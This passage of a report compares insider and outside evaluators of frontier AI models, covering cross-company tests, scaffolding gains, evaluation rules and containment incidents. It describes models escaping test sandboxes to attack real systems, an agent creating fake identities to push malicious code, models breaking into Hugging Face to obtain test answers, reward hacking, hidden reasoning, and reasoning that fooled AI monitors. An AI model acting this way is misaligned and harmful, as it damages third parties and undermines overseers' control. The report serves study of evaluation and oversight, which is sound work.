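| One billion tokens at the upper-bound rate | $1,200 | $936,000 |

A small organisation could afford the first two. The third is closer to the budget OpenAI assumed for an attacker on gpt-oss, and it may soon be realistic. AISI estimates that an agent can use millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. In one test by Epoch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild a piece of software.

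These figures leave out salaries, the cost of building the tests, and any repeat runs on checkpoints or helpful-only versions. Prices vary between models and usually fall over time.

Some outside evaluators rely on developers for compute. METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens. If a developer provides free access but too few tokens, an evaluator could still underestimate the model's capabilities.

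### When everyone has the weights

Outside evaluators of an open-weight model have the same weights as its developer. If they still find less than the developer does, the reason must be that they have less compute, less knowledge of the training, or less skill.

Outsiders can do some of this work. Greenblatt and colleagues, from Redwood Research and the University of Cambridge, fine-tuned open-weight models with about 7 billion weights. But they had trouble getting PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, to work. They also had too little compute to study models that hide abilities from the start of training, except in a toy version. OpenAI ran reinforcement learning on a version of gpt-oss with about 120 billion weights. Its staff may have been more skilled, but they also had ready-made software and far more compute.

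METR has also tested open-weight models on its own. It lists three evaluations of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba (which makes Qwen) in the first half of 2025, all marked "No company involvement". METR describes its evaluations of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as partnerships.

OpenAI was in an outsider's position when it compared gpt-oss with other companies' open-weight models. It had the weights of DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, but it didn't fine-tune them for harm or give them the same tools as gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore underestimated the worst those models could do, and explain that they didn't have the capacity to train every model in the comparison.

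So the same skilled staff tested rival models less thoroughly than their own, even though they had the weights. They didn't say whether the constraint was compute or staff time. The mistake was at least on the side of caution, because it made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to models already available.

OpenAI's records gave it another advantage, separate from skill and access to weights. It had roughly halved the amount of some biology-related material in the training data for gpt-oss. To test the effect, its staff compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had similar general abilities but was trained without that reduction. After they trained both models not to refuse, the two got similar biology scores, so the reduction seemed to have had little effect. An outsider could download gpt-oss but couldn't have made this comparison, because it required knowing what was in both models' training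 data and being able to train o4-mini.

gpt-oss would also be a good model for a direct test of skill. Outsiders could take the released weights, spend about as much as OpenAI assumed an attacker would, and try to match the scores OpenAI published. If they succeeded, it would be hard to argue that they lacked the skill for this kind of elicitation. If they fell short, the cause might still be OpenAI's data or software, unless it lent them both. OpenAI would also have to share its internal tests, and small differences in the scores wouldn't mean much, because its staff had trained a near-final checkpoint and not the version that everyone else can download.

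## How do insiders and outsiders compare when neither has inside information?

OpenAI's staff tested rival open-weight models less thoroughly than their own. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also each ran some of their internal safety tests on the other's closed, publicly available models, and both published the results on 27 August.

This is the closest anyone has come to testing insiders without inputs, the case in the invented example of four teams that is hardest to find evidence for. Skilled staff had to work with models they hadn't trained and knew much less about.

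### What each company could see

Each company tested the other's models through the public API, which lets outside software use a model. Each relaxed some of the safety filters around its own models so the filters wouldn't interfere with the tests. The models themselves were the public versions, so they still had any refusals learned in training.

| | Anthropic testing OpenAI | OpenAI testing Anthropic |
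|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Access | Public API, some filters relaxed | Public API, some filters relaxed |
| Reasoning text | Not available | Available |
| Main tests | Long simulated situations, mostly run by a Claude-based agent | Conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, factual questions, scheming |
| Admitted limits | Scaffold built for Claude, no test of o3-pro, little experience with the models | Many tests built against OpenAI's models, less familiarity with Claude, grading errors |

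The Anthropic testers kept some of their usual resources. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes an auditing agent that ran on a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4 and held thousands of simulated conversations with the models. Few outsiders have a helpful-only frontier model for testing. The Anthropic team was therefore better equipped than most outside evaluators, even though it saw little more of OpenAI's models than those evaluators do.

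### What they found

Anthropic's team found no Anthropic or OpenAI model to be egregiously misaligned, and thought o3 was at least as well aligned as Anthropic's own models. The team was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which often helped simulated users with clearly harmful tasks, such as planning terrorist attacks. In most cases the user only had to ask directly. Every model except o3 flattered users to some degree, and several sometimes eventually encouraged users who seemed delusional.

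OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models followed their deployer's instructions well, even when a user tried to override them. Without web access, the models refused to answer up to 70% of factual questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered far more of these questions but also made more things up. OpenAI also ran 13 scheming scenarios 100 times each to see whether a model would misbehave and then lie about it, and found almost no difference between the two companies' models.

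Skilled people can find real problems with little more than public access, but it is harder to say how much they missed. OpenAI said that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched its own research priorities, but neither company published a list of known flaws to compare with the other's findings. OpenAI also valued Anthropic's tests of less conventional subjects, such as whistleblowing and the models' tendency to drift into spiritual talk. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a similar benefit from outside evaluators, who can think of new ways to probe a model.

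### Mistakes with an unfamiliar model

Anthropic's team had trouble getting OpenAI's models to use tools. Its scaffold, built for Claude, put tool requests in the text of the conversation instead of using the tool functions in OpenAI's API. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6% of all transcripts, usually by saying they would use a tool and then stopping. Bowman and colleagues say the scaffold almost certainly caused these errors, and that many other outside users work the same way.

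Another scaffold problem may have made OpenAI's models look much worse at sabotage than they were. In a test called SHADE-Arena, a model tries to complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. The Claude models succeeded significantly more often than OpenAI's, but Anthropic's software didn't preserve a model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next, which may have hurt o3 and o4-mini in particular. An outsider whose scaffold can't save notes makes the same kind of mistake.

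Without the reasoning text, Anthropic also couldn't run some of its usual tests. OpenAI could read Claude's reasoning, and it noticed that o3 was typically explicit when it planned to lie, while Opus 4 often seemed to avoid words connected with deception even as it deceived. Anthropic's staff couldn't have made that comparison, however skilled they were. Barnes had complained about the same restriction on o1. Some of Anthropic's tests also relied on prefilling, which OpenAI's API didn't offer to outside users, according to an unofficial summary of *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*.

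OpenAI's difficulties came more from the tests it brought. For one set, people had searched for conversations that got specific OpenAI models to break their instructions, and OpenAI then replayed these to Claude. A model tested on attacks selected for beating another model will probably look safer than that model, even if a fresh search would find as many attacks that beat it just as easily. OpenAI acknowledged this and said that Claude's strong results on the test were to be expected.

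OpenAI's automatic grader also often counted a response as a failure when the model had declined politely or steered the user toward something harmless, and it made this mistake more often with Claude than with OpenAI's models. OpenAI's staff read many of the transcripts, which took skill and patience but no special access, and concluded that grading errors explained most of the apparent gap between Claude and OpenAI's reasoning models on one jailbreak test.

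Many of these limits look like the ones outsiders report. Both companies also said they knew their own models better, so neither tried to make precise comparisons. This suggests that some of what looks like general skill in a developer's staff is familiarity with one family of models, and that staff lose part of that advantage when they test another developer's models. But lack of effort may also explain some of the problems, since both companies chose to reuse their internal tests with few changes. Anthropic's engineers could surely have written a scaffold that used OpenAI's tool functions properly if they had spent a few more weeks on it.

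### Talks about doing it again

Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access shortly after the tests, alleging that OpenAI had broken its terms of service by using Claude data for competitive purposes, according to iAfrica's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests*. Nicholas Carlini, who worked on the tests at Anthropic, still hoped they would become a regular practice.

In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's models again. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) cites a report by The Information that each company would get API access to the other's commercial models and agree not to keep the data it collected. They had not yet reached a deal.

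These terms would return both companies' staff to roughly the position they had in 2025. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models* contrasts the plan with using embedded evaluators. If the rule on data covers transcripts, testers also couldn't revisit old conversations when a new concern came up.

### Project Zero and Meta's benchmark

The cross-tests show what skilled people lose when they test models other than their own. Cases where a second team tests the same model with the same access help show how much skill matters by itself.

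One case from 2024 comes close to this comparison. *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) presented cybersecurity tests that Meta had developed. In some, a model had to find a flaw in a small program and give an input that would trigger it. No model did very well, and Meta's team concluded that the models of the time were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence.

Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought the tests were unrealistically hard. A model received the whole program and had to give a single answer without writing out any reasoning. Human researchers would form a guess, try it and learn from the result. So Glazunov and Brand built a scaffold called Naptime that let the model work this way. The model could reason at length, look up parts of the code, run short scripts and watch the program as it ran. Each attempt could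 have up to 16 steps, and software checked whether the final answer worked.

The top score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on the buffer overflow tests and from 0.24 to 0.76 on the memory corruption tests. A score of 1.00 means passing every challenge. GPT-4 Turbo achieved both new top scores. OpenAI built that model, so Meta's and Google's teams were both outsiders to it.

The second of these gains is smaller than it looks. Some of the memory corruption tests had an easy solution that nobody had intended, and when Glazunov and Brand removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's score fell from 0.76 to 0.55. They had also given the model up to 20 attempts at each challenge. They published results with and without the extra attempts, so it is possible to separate the effect of the scaffold from the effect of trying more often:

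| GPT-4 Turbo's score | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Memory corruption, corrected | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

In the second row, all four scores use a more reliable crash detector that Glazunov and Brand added to Meta's tests.

On the buffer overflow tests, the scaffold alone added 0.69 to the score, while 20 attempts with Meta's prompt added 0.18. On the memory corruption tests, the scaffold and the extra attempts each added 0.06 alone, but 0.29 together. More than half of that gain came from combining them. Glazunov and Brand had hoped that a model would consider several ideas within one attempt, but found this very inefficient. A good scaffold therefore helped an evaluator much more if they had the compute to run it repeatedly.

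Repeated attempts mostly take compute, while building the scaffold takes skill. One Naptime attempt also uses more compute than a single short answer, but some of the improvements needed almost no extra compute. Meta didn't explain in its prompt that the model had to exploit a flaw to pass the buffer overflow tests. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence explaining this, the score of Google's smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash model rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

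The scaffold didn't help every model. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.21 on the buffer overflow tests after 20 attempts in Naptime and 0.19 without Naptime, perhaps because it lacked the same sentence of explanation. On the corrected memory corruption tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse with Naptime when it had only one attempt. Naptime requires a model to chain several tools together, which weaker models often failed to do.

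Naptime's gains were large partly because its starting point was poor. METR's scaffolding improved GPT-4's results much less that year, but METR started from an agent that could already use tools. Meta's team also may not have been aiming for the highest possible score, since using a single simple prompt makes it easier to compare many models. Even so, Meta's team underestimated what the models could do, and a team with no better access to GPT-4 Turbo showed this. The skill that mattered was knowing how security researchers work, which doesn't require experience training frontier models.

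### XBOW's claim about GPT-5

XBOW sells an AI system that looks for weaknesses in software by trying to break into it, with permission. A week after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, de Moor and Ziegler (2025) claimed in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* that the model was far better at this than OpenAI's tests had suggested.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that GPT-5 was about as good as o3 at hacking challenges and could not complete any of OpenAI's simulated network attacks unaided. In response, XBOW reported results from putting GPT-5 into its own system in place of a combination of Claude Sonnet and Gemini models. The pass rate on XBOW's internal tests rose from 55% to 79%. On live targets, the system broke into nearly twice as many in the same time. The median number of steps it needed to exploit a flaw fell from 24 to 17.

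However, XBOW changed the model between these runs and kept the scaffold the same. The rise from 55% to 79% shows that GPT-5 was better than the Sonnet and Gemini combination in XBOW's system. It doesn't show how much the system added to GPT-5. We also can't compare it directly with OpenAI's results, which came from different tasks and used o3 as the main comparison.

A score for o3 in XBOW's system would have helped show whether OpenAI's tests had hidden a real difference between o3 and GPT-5, which scored 79% there. An o3 score of 50% would have been good evidence that they had, while 75% would have roughly supported OpenAI's description of the two models as comparable. De Moor and Ziegler say only that they "didn't get much joy out of o3", which suggests a real difference but isn't a measurement.

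Their explanation is still plausible. They had built tools that language models find easy to use, specialised agents, and a coordinator that decides which leads to follow. They also noticed that GPT-5 could write long sequences of commands correctly, and a test that rarely calls for this ability might well miss it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results apply much beyond the specific settings of the test.

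De Moor and Ziegler said they weren't disputing OpenAI's own assessment. OpenAI had warned that its results were probably lower bounds, because a better scaffold could raise them substantially. So even with all their resources, its staff didn't claim to have found the most that GPT-5 could do. By August 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' capabilities at maximum reasoning effort to get an upper bound. That rules out limited reasoning effort as a cause of low scores, but someone else's scaffold might still do better.

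XBOW had an obvious commercial reason to credit its platform, and no independent team appears to have repeated its comparison. The nearest outside evidence is more modest and comes from Irregular, which tested GPT-5 on its own security challenges at OpenAI's request. Irregular found that the model had become meaningfully better at planning and carrying out several steps, but sometimes identified the right approach and then failed to act on it. It judged that GPT-5 was still not a dependable tool for attackers. Irregular had interests of its own because it was working with OpenAI, and it didn't use XBOW's system.

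Naptime therefore supports the claim that skill matters at equal access much better than XBOW's result does. Both cases come from teams that chose to publish a success. A team that failed to beat the published score would probably not have announced it, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often outsiders do better. Both cases are also about cybersecurity, where software can often check whether an answer works. A scaffold for biology, or for testing a model's honesty, may have no such check to rely on.

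### Scaffolds that other people can use

Once somebody releases a scaffold, less skilled evaluators can use it. Bowman and colleagues think that publishing test materials may do more good than further joint exercises, which take a lot of organising. Anthropic was preparing SHADE-Arena and its auditing agent for wide use during the cross-tests.

Outsiders have already improved on one of these tools. Anthropic open-sourced Petri, its automated auditing program, and AISI built a more realistic scaffold on top of it. When AISI ran real coding tasks through this scaffold, models couldn't reliably tell the results from genuine use, though they could still recognise the scenarios about safety to some extent.

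## How well do outsiders perform once they have access?

In 2026, individual researchers from METR and Redwood Research had inside access at Anthropic or OpenAI for about three weeks at a time and found weaknesses in the companies' internal monitoring, according to METR (2026) and the news outlet CNA.

This is evidence against the view that outsiders lack only skill. They found weaknesses that were new to the companies, whose own staff had worked with the same systems for longer. If outsiders found less than insiders only because they were less skilled, access should have helped them very little.

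This is still weak evidence, because it rests on three placements. METR and Redwood chose whom to send, and presumably chose people who were unusually good at this work, so their success shows what some outsiders can do but is little evidence about the rest. Anthropic's staff were also available to answer questions, as they were for METR's November assessment. And since nobody knew how many weaknesses there were, the researchers may have found most of them or only a few. Giving an engineer from another team at the same company the same three weeks would have helped show how much someone new to the system can find without being an outsider.

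The six-day investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack is a similar case. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* notes that the outsiders' report contained figures missing from earlier accounts, which had all come from the parties involved. But OpenAI already had the underlying data, so the new figures may reflect the investigators' independence as much as their skill.

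### One company's open connection

The clearest failures by an outside evaluator came to light in the summer of 2026. They happened in capture-the-flag tests, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. Testers often switch off the model's cyber safeguards, so the test machines need to be sealed off from real systems.

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for signs of internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. In one, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems ran it. All three involved test environments belonging to Irregular, the security company that had also tested GPT-5. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it had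 no internet access, but Irregular's machines were online.

OpenAI (2026) reported a similar incident. Irregular had given a fictional target a name that matched a real website's address, and an OpenAI model broke into the real site. One of Anthropic's three cases also began with a matching name. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*, Meta said a misconfiguration by its evaluator had let its model Muse Spark 1.1 reach the internet and exploit a weakness at another company. Meta had not published a full report. Irregular's spokesperson attributed Meta's incident to the same problem Anthropic had disclosed.

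Three developers reported the same mistake because all three were Irregular's customers, so their disclosures are better evidence about that one company's error than about outside evaluators in general.

It is harder to tell who should have caught the mistake. Anthropic blamed "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner" but didn't say what each side had understood. It said neither company had known that the machines were online. It listed checks that could have helped, such as testing every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs during the tests, and accepted that both companies could have reviewed the records more thoroughly, but it didn't say which company was responsible for the checks or the review.

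ComplexDiscovery notes that the contracts aren't public. In a September letter to Anthropic's chief executive, US congressman Greg Casar (2026) asked who, if anyone, had been responsible for reviewing the network logs. He said Anthropic's reply to his previous letter had not addressed his question about whether anyone had seen unusual activity.

Communication failed. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it was offline, but the machines Irregular ran were online, and evidently nobody compared the two. Basic competence, or at least care, was lacking too. Before a test, someone could have confirmed that one of the machines couldn't reach an outside address, and searched for the fictional company's name. Neither check requires a helpful-only model, training records or much compute. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy called keeping models offline a matter of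 "basic control measures" in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

Missing information about the models therefore does little to excuse Irregular, or Anthropic, which knew far more about Claude and still didn't notice.

Anthropic now asks everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices, which it says it also follows. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) tells partners to verify before each evaluation that the test environment is sealed, confirm that the task has a solution, and monitor the model in real time. Prompts should give instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of making claims ("You do not have internet access"), because a claim can turn out to be false. A competent engineer could do most of this without knowing how Anthropic trained the model. But partners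 should also first have the model itself try to escape, under close supervision, and that does depend on access.

### When the internet was on deliberately

AISI made a different kind of mistake in July. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in total against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused the code.

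AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and admits that it didn't revisit this judgement quickly enough. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Some prompts were also wrong, which made the challenge appear to agents to be solvable only by going beyond what AISI had intended. AISI's staff knew how to build tighter network controls, since all its other evaluations already used them, but they misjudged when the controls were needed.

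More information from Anthropic might have helped a little. During an overhaul that began in April, Anthropic flagged over 10% of its training environments for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could get by cheating. It suspects that such faults contributed to the incidents in Irregular's tests. A tester who knew about them might have supervised Mythos 5 more closely. But Anthropic says its audits before release had not revealed signs of misalignment this severe, so it could not have warned testers about it.

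AISI caught the problem three days after it began. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped the runs within an hour. This was partly luck, because an agent's use of the anonymity network Tor set off the alert. Anthropic, by contrast, took until August to discover a fourth incident, from January, in its tests with the same partner.

### Insiders fail too

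OpenAI's own staff built the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. According to ComplexDiscovery, the test machines had no direct internet access. The models found a previously unknown flaw in a program that supplied software packages, used it to reach a machine that was online, and from there broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers.

| Test | Who built it | What went wrong | How it came to light |
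|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models | Irregular | Machines were online by mistake | Anthropic searched old transcripts |
| OpenAI models | Irregular | Machines were online by mistake | Irregular told OpenAI |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | AISI | Internet was on, without suitable monitoring | AISI's security team noticed odd traffic |
| OpenAI models in ExploitGym | OpenAI | Models exploited an unknown flaw | Hugging Face detected the attack |

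OpenAI's barrier was better than Irregular's, since its models needed a new exploit to get past it. But according to Casar, OpenAI's report acknowledges that an internal team saw the agents communicating without permission in late May, and that nobody escalated the matter. The team had inside access, yet the warning still didn't reach the people who could have acted on it.

Anthropic's staff also made mistakes much like Irregular's. When they checked their internal tests, they found several misconfigured environments that models had exploited, though none of the incidents affected systems outside the test environment. They also found that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the chain of thought, which can teach a model to hide its reasoning. In some cases, human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms.

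Full information, access and compute didn't guarantee a correct reading of the evidence, either. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Its researchers later reran parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, examined the models' activations, and concluded that Claude had been biased towards that belief and reckless in pursuing its task. They said they should not have made such strong claims based on Claude's words alone, and partly blamed the hurry to disclose.

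None of this shows whether insiders or outsiders make such mistakes more often. AISI found unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, while Anthropic's first search found six runs among 141,006. These rates aren't comparable, because AISI had deliberately turned on internet access and most of Anthropic's runs had none. A fair comparison would need insiders and outsiders to run the same test on the same models.

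### The security skills that access requires

An outsider with access to unreleased models also has secrets to protect. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March, an attacker stole a key that METR used to run public models and spent about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. A METR researcher had put an app written largely by AI on a personal server, and a fault had silently disabled its login check.

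In May, METR accidentally exposed a way to search its unpublished evaluation data, which included some output from sensitive models that should have been stored elsewhere. An independent security researcher reported the fault. METR believes that no attacker obtained sensitive information. Its initial scan also found no sign that agents had attacked third parties in its own evaluations.

Both a lapse in skill and the terms of METR's access contributed to the stolen key incident. The researcher's app was a security mistake, but METR was slow to notice the spending partly because its credits were free, with no bill to check and no way to set a limit on the key. Its staff were also used to seeing strange error messages in large tests of unreleased models. METR has since hired a security lead and added spending alerts. Someone who is very good at testing models may know little about protecting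 a server, so deeper access can leave a small organisation short of a skill it didn't need before.

### What six people can cover

In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, responded that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He told Global Security Mag that the six would spend most of their capacity just keeping up with the company's internal reviews, training records and test results.

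In its search for further incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, and the first stage flagged 9.2 million for closer review. Six people who each read one flagged transcript a minute for eight hours a day would read 2,880 a day and need about 3,200 working days, or nearly 13 years, to finish. The most important transcripts would take far longer than a minute each to read, because the runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

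Anthropic used Claude for the second stage. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says almost no other developer could search on this scale. Outsiders with full access to the transcripts would still need a lot of compute to search them, and couldn't fully trust the result. Anthropic found that one set of its AI monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning persuaded them that the model was in a simulation. METR and Redwood had run into the same weakness when they used AI models to analyse the Hugging Face attack.

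A small outside team can still be useful without reading everything. Anthropic's first search missed the set of transcripts containing the January incident, and its staff found them only while assembling files to share with METR.

Compute may remain scarce even for evaluators who are treated like employees. Bloomberg's *Google's Own AI Researchers Jockey for Access to Its Computing* (2026) reports that Google's own AI researchers have to queue for it. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that testers outside the companies often share a single connection to a model, with a cap on usage.

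Some tests also need material that developers can't simply hand over. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models would exploit serious unpublished flaws. Canal said that to build it responsibly, he would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. For a test with 20 flaws, that would come to $1 million to $2 million, not including the cost of running the models.

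One frontier developer told Canal that its model could find new flaws on the open internet by itself. That would be cheaper, but it would mean running a capable hacking model against real systems. It would also bias the test, because flaws the model has already found can't be used to measure how many it would miss.

Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, argues that evaluators need both access and expertise suited to the systems they assess. EconoTimes reports her view that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, and that repeating a test may require the model's weights. She also said that a better scaffold could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, a point Naptime's results support. Hugging Face was in early talks with Anthropic about doing evaluation work, so it has an interest in who counts as a qualified evaluator.

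### Skill that comes from earlier access

Anthropic's monitoring of its own training shows how access can build skill. The company has been developing tools for this since Claude Sonnet 3.7, when it didn't notice the model's tendency to reward hack until late in training. It began with a few classifiers and built up to an automated review of every training environment over several generations of models. Its staff presumably learned a lot from each attempt, while equally talented outsiders had no training runs to practise on.

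This makes it unclear why, in the invented example of four teams, insiders found 80 flaws and outsiders with the same inputs found 65. The outsiders might be less talented, or they might have had the inputs for a week while the insiders had used them for years.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by testing evaluators repeatedly. They could recruit 40 outside evaluators and give 20 of them, chosen at random, a year's access to a developer's models, tools and training records. At the start and end of the year, all 40 would get a short introduction to the tools and then use full access to look for planted flaws, which would have to be new each time.

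Suppose both groups of outsiders find 65 flaws at the start, and a year later the group with access finds 77 while the other finds 68. Access would then account for 9 of the first group's 12 extra flaws, and the other 3 would come from whatever both groups learned anyway. If insiders still found 80, most of the original 15-flaw gap would have come from outsiders' lack of practice. If both groups of outsiders finished on 68, the group with access would have learned nothing extra from it. It would then be more likely that the gap comes from differences in talent or education, or that a year is too short to close it.

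Developers may already have the records for a cheaper comparison. They could find applicants who narrowly got or narrowly missed a testing job, and test both groups a few years later on a model that neither had seen. The two groups probably had similar abilities when they applied, so if those who got the job did much better, that would suggest that working at a developer had taught them the skill. But they would also have had experienced colleagues to learn from, and an outsider with the same files and models might not.

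## What must developers share under current laws and agreements?

Most outside evaluators can access a model only because its developer has agreed to let them. Developers of the most capable models also have legal duties in the European Union, and a bill in the US Congress would create some in the United States. Some of these laws and agreements give evaluators information, model access, compute or time, others set a standard of competence that evaluators have to meet, and a few do both.

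### What developers promise under the EU Code

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers whose models carry "systemic risk", such as the risk of helping people make biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks. The Act presumes a model carries this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A Code of Practice explains how developers can meet the duties. In a statement in Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be affected.

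The Code is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out. Developers can show in other ways that they comply with the Act. But those who sign make fairly detailed promises about evaluators. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists what evaluation teams should get:

| | What signatories agree to provide |
|---|---|
| Model access | Activations, gradients, raw outputs, chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards, as appropriate |
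| Information | System prompt, relevant training data, test sets and earlier results, as appropriate |
| Time | Enough to design, debug, run and analyse the tests; at least 20 business days for most of them |
| Compute and support | Enough for long, parallel and repeated runs, with engineers to find faults that lower the scores |

Signatories promise these things to outside evaluators as well as to their own teams. Together, these promises cover nearly everything that outside evaluators tend to lack.

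The Code's weakness is its use of vague words such as "adequate" and "appropriate". A developer could decide that activations aren't appropriate for a biology test, or that a routine test needs only ten days, and still claim to follow the Code. Charnock and colleagues proposed their three access levels partly to define these words more precisely.

Signatories also agree to elicit a model's abilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it could. This helps outside evaluators argue for a larger budget, because they can point to what an attacker would spend.

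After release, signatories also promise to give an "adequate number" of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Seeing the chain of thought would address Barnes's complaint about o1's hidden reasoning. Signatories agree not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and not to delay publication by more than 30 business days except in unusual cases.

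Signatories must also tell the EU's AI Office what access and resources they gave to their own evaluators and to outsiders, so the office could compare the two. If a developer's team had 60 days and a helpful-only model while the outsiders had 20 days and the public version, the office would have good reason not to attribute a difference in their findings to skill.

### When a developer finds nobody qualified

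Developers who sign the Code must have outsiders evaluate a model before release, with two exceptions. The first is for models that are about as safe as an earlier model, or safer. A new frontier model will rarely qualify, because to do so it must score no higher on the relevant tests than the earlier model. The second exception is for developers who look for a qualified outside evaluator and can't find one.

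Because of the second exception, the claim that outsiders lack expertise has legal consequences. A developer can release a frontier model that no outsider has tested if it can show that no suitable evaluator was available.

During the drafting, the think tank interface had similarly recommended in its *Position Statement* that outside assessment be the default, with exemptions only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor. The think tank argued that the field was still young and that a firm requirement would give new evaluators the certainty to enter it. It also wanted the AI Office to accredit assessors.

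Under the final Code, developers should start searching for outside evaluators early, and the search could include a public call lasting 20 business days. If the evaluation then takes another 20 business days, the two together take eight weeks, so a developer who starts looking a month before release has too little time for both.

To count as qualified, an outside evaluator must have significant knowledge of the risk, experience in testing models and adequate information security, and must agree to protect any confidential information it receives. A developer can therefore fail to find a qualified evaluator even when some candidates have the expertise to test its model. Suppose six organisations answer a developer's call. Two know too little about the risk, two have weak information security, and two refuse the confidentiality terms. The developer can truthfully report that it found nobody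 qualified, though four of the six had the expertise.

The exception could also become easier to claim over time, because if developers give few outsiders access before release, fewer will gain the experience needed to qualify.

The expertise required is not especially rare. The Code suggests that members of evaluation teams could have a PhD or equivalent research experience relevant to the risk, experience developing a widely used evaluation method, or three years of work in a directly relevant field. None of these requires a job at a frontier developer, and people can practise on open-weight models.

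A developer that uses the exception must justify it to the AI Office and allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The Code doesn't specify how much to allow, so in practice the AI Office would have to judge whether the developer had searched properly and been cautious enough.

### What the Commission can demand

The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among the Commission's powers. Article 91 of the Act covers requests for information, and Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do it. Unlike most outside evaluators, those experts would have a regulator that can demand access for them.

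But the AI Office could receive far more records than it can read, as METR's six staff at Anthropic did. In July 2025, the drafters endorsed a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They considered the number and quality of its staff important to the rules' success.

### The FRONTIER Act would license evaluators

The main federal proposal in the United States emphasizes evaluators' competence more. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors from both parties. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that vary with the developer's size. It would also set uniform national standards, because the sponsors want to avoid differing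 state laws.

Under the bill, the government would license competing organisations to verify whether developers had adequately reduced catastrophic risks, and could revoke the licence of any that did poor work. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes this approach, likes that the bill doesn't write a single testing method into law, so verifiers could improve their methods as the science develops. It also wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses early.

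Licensing could keep out incompetent evaluators, but the government may find it hard to judge their work by results. Catastrophes are rare, so a poor evaluator could approve dangerous models for years before one caused obvious harm. It might be better to test applicants on models with planted flaws, like those used in auditing games.

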